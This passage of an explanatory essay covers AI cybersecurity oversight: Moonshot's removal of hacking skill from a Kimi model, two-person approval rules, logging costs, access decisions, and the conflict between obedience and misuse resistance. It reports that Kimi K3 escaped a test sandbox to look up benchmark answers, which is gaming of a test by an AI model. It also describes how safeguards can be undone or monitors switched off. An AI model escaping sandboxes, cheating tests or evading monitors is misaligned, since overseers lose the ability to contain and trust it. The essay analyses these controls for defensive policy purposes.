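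| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, although the filter may also have missed some material. Users can restore some of what Moonshot removed by training the model further or by including hacking guides in their requests. The model can read a million tokens at once, about the length of several long books.

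Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). That is a more modest aim than making the model safe. The release is defensible by that standard, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher and Moonshot considers the best closed models stronger still. But the standard covers only capability. Closed models can come with classifiers, identity checks and monitoring, so a slightly weaker open model may still be more useful to an attacker.

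### Requiring two people

None of these controls apply to the people who run them. An employee who can switch off a classifier, delete logs or copy a model's weights doesn't need to find a way around the safeguards. A two-person rule requires separate approval from two people before anyone can take such a step. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already has a version of this rule for biometric matches.

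Suppose one employee in 1,000 would abuse such a power. If the company picks the second person at random, both people would be willing to abuse it in only about one pair in a million. The protection is much weaker if employees can choose their partners, and it may vanish if both take orders from the same manager. The second person should therefore come from outside the first one's chain of command. This doesn't help if the whole organisation wants to cause harm, as an intelligence agency might. The check then has to come from the model's supplier, a court or another outside body.

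Two-person approval is slow and prone to approval fatigue, so it suits a few decisions with large consequences, such as lifting safeguards for a customer, exporting weights or retraining a model to change what it refuses. Anthropic's verification programme uses a lighter check for security firms that want to use its models on their customers' systems. A named company officer must sign off on each service. This makes someone besides the user accountable without requiring the officer to approve each use.

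### What these controls cost

Keeping records exposes the work of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic logs each time its staff look at the stored data, doesn't train models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that governments might gain access to data kept for safety monitoring. Anthropic plans to let some organisations store the records on systems they control, which would protect their secrets. But an organisation that misused the model would then hold the evidence, so those systems would need to prevent it from deleting or altering the records.

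Restrictions delay legitimate researchers and sometimes deny them the best model. A security researcher writing in AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved through the verification programme that afternoon. Biologists faced tighter limits when Fable 5 came out, because it sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model and only a few researchers were to get exemptions. Restrictions can also weaken security, since a hospital that can't use the best model to find its own flaws may be easier to attack. Moonshot makes a similar argument for open weights, which let more organisations inspect old software.

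Whoever controls access also decides who gets this protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports. Defenders who relied on the models abruptly lost access. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such decisions fairer, though very detailed criteria could help attackers pass the checks.

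### Where user controls and AI checks support each other

The same records can help investigators oversee both people and AI. If a coding agent deletes a customer database, the user may have ordered it, a thief may have ordered it through the user's account, or the agent may have done it without being asked. Investigators can tell which happened from a log of the instructions, the agent's actions and each approval, provided that neither the user nor the agent can edit the log. The company would then know whether to close the account, secure it or retrain the model. If the log also records who changed the safeguards, investigators can check the company's own staff.

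Tests can cover both risks too. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic counted both deception by the model and cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour. Kimi K3 had both kinds of problem. It helped with hacking and, according to Constantin, escaped from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. A secure sandbox can contain a harmful action whether the user or the model chose it, but not if the user controls the sandbox, as anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer does.

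### Obedience and resistance to misuse

The two kinds of oversight conflict because they require different degrees of obedience from an AI system. A system that always obeys its user is easy to correct, because it stops when told to and accepts changes, but it is also easy to misuse. If it instead judges instructions for itself, it can refuse an attacker, but it might also mistake an honest overseer for one and refuse correction.

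Developers can reduce this conflict by building systems that can refuse a task but don't resist control. A system could decline to write malware but always stop when an authorised person tells it to. If it wrongly refuses a legitimate task, people can do the work another way, but if it resists being stopped, they may be unable to correct its mistakes. Some conflict remains, because an intruder who gains the authority to stop a company's AI security monitor can switch it off before attacking.

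Retraining is a harder case because developers need to be able to correct a model's behaviour, and the same power lets them remove its refusals. A model that accepts all retraining can't protect anyone from its developer, but resisting some retraining might preserve a dangerous fault. Because a model's judgement is hard to verify, it seems safer to have the model accept retraining and to require several people to authorise it.

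Separate classifiers can also reduce the conflict. Anthropic can give vetted defenders and the public the same model with different restrictions, and it can correct a classifier's mistakes without retraining the model. The model then has less need to judge who deserves its help. But the more a company relies on separate classifiers instead of the model's own refusals, the more a thief gains by stealing the weights, because the classifiers aren't part of the weights.
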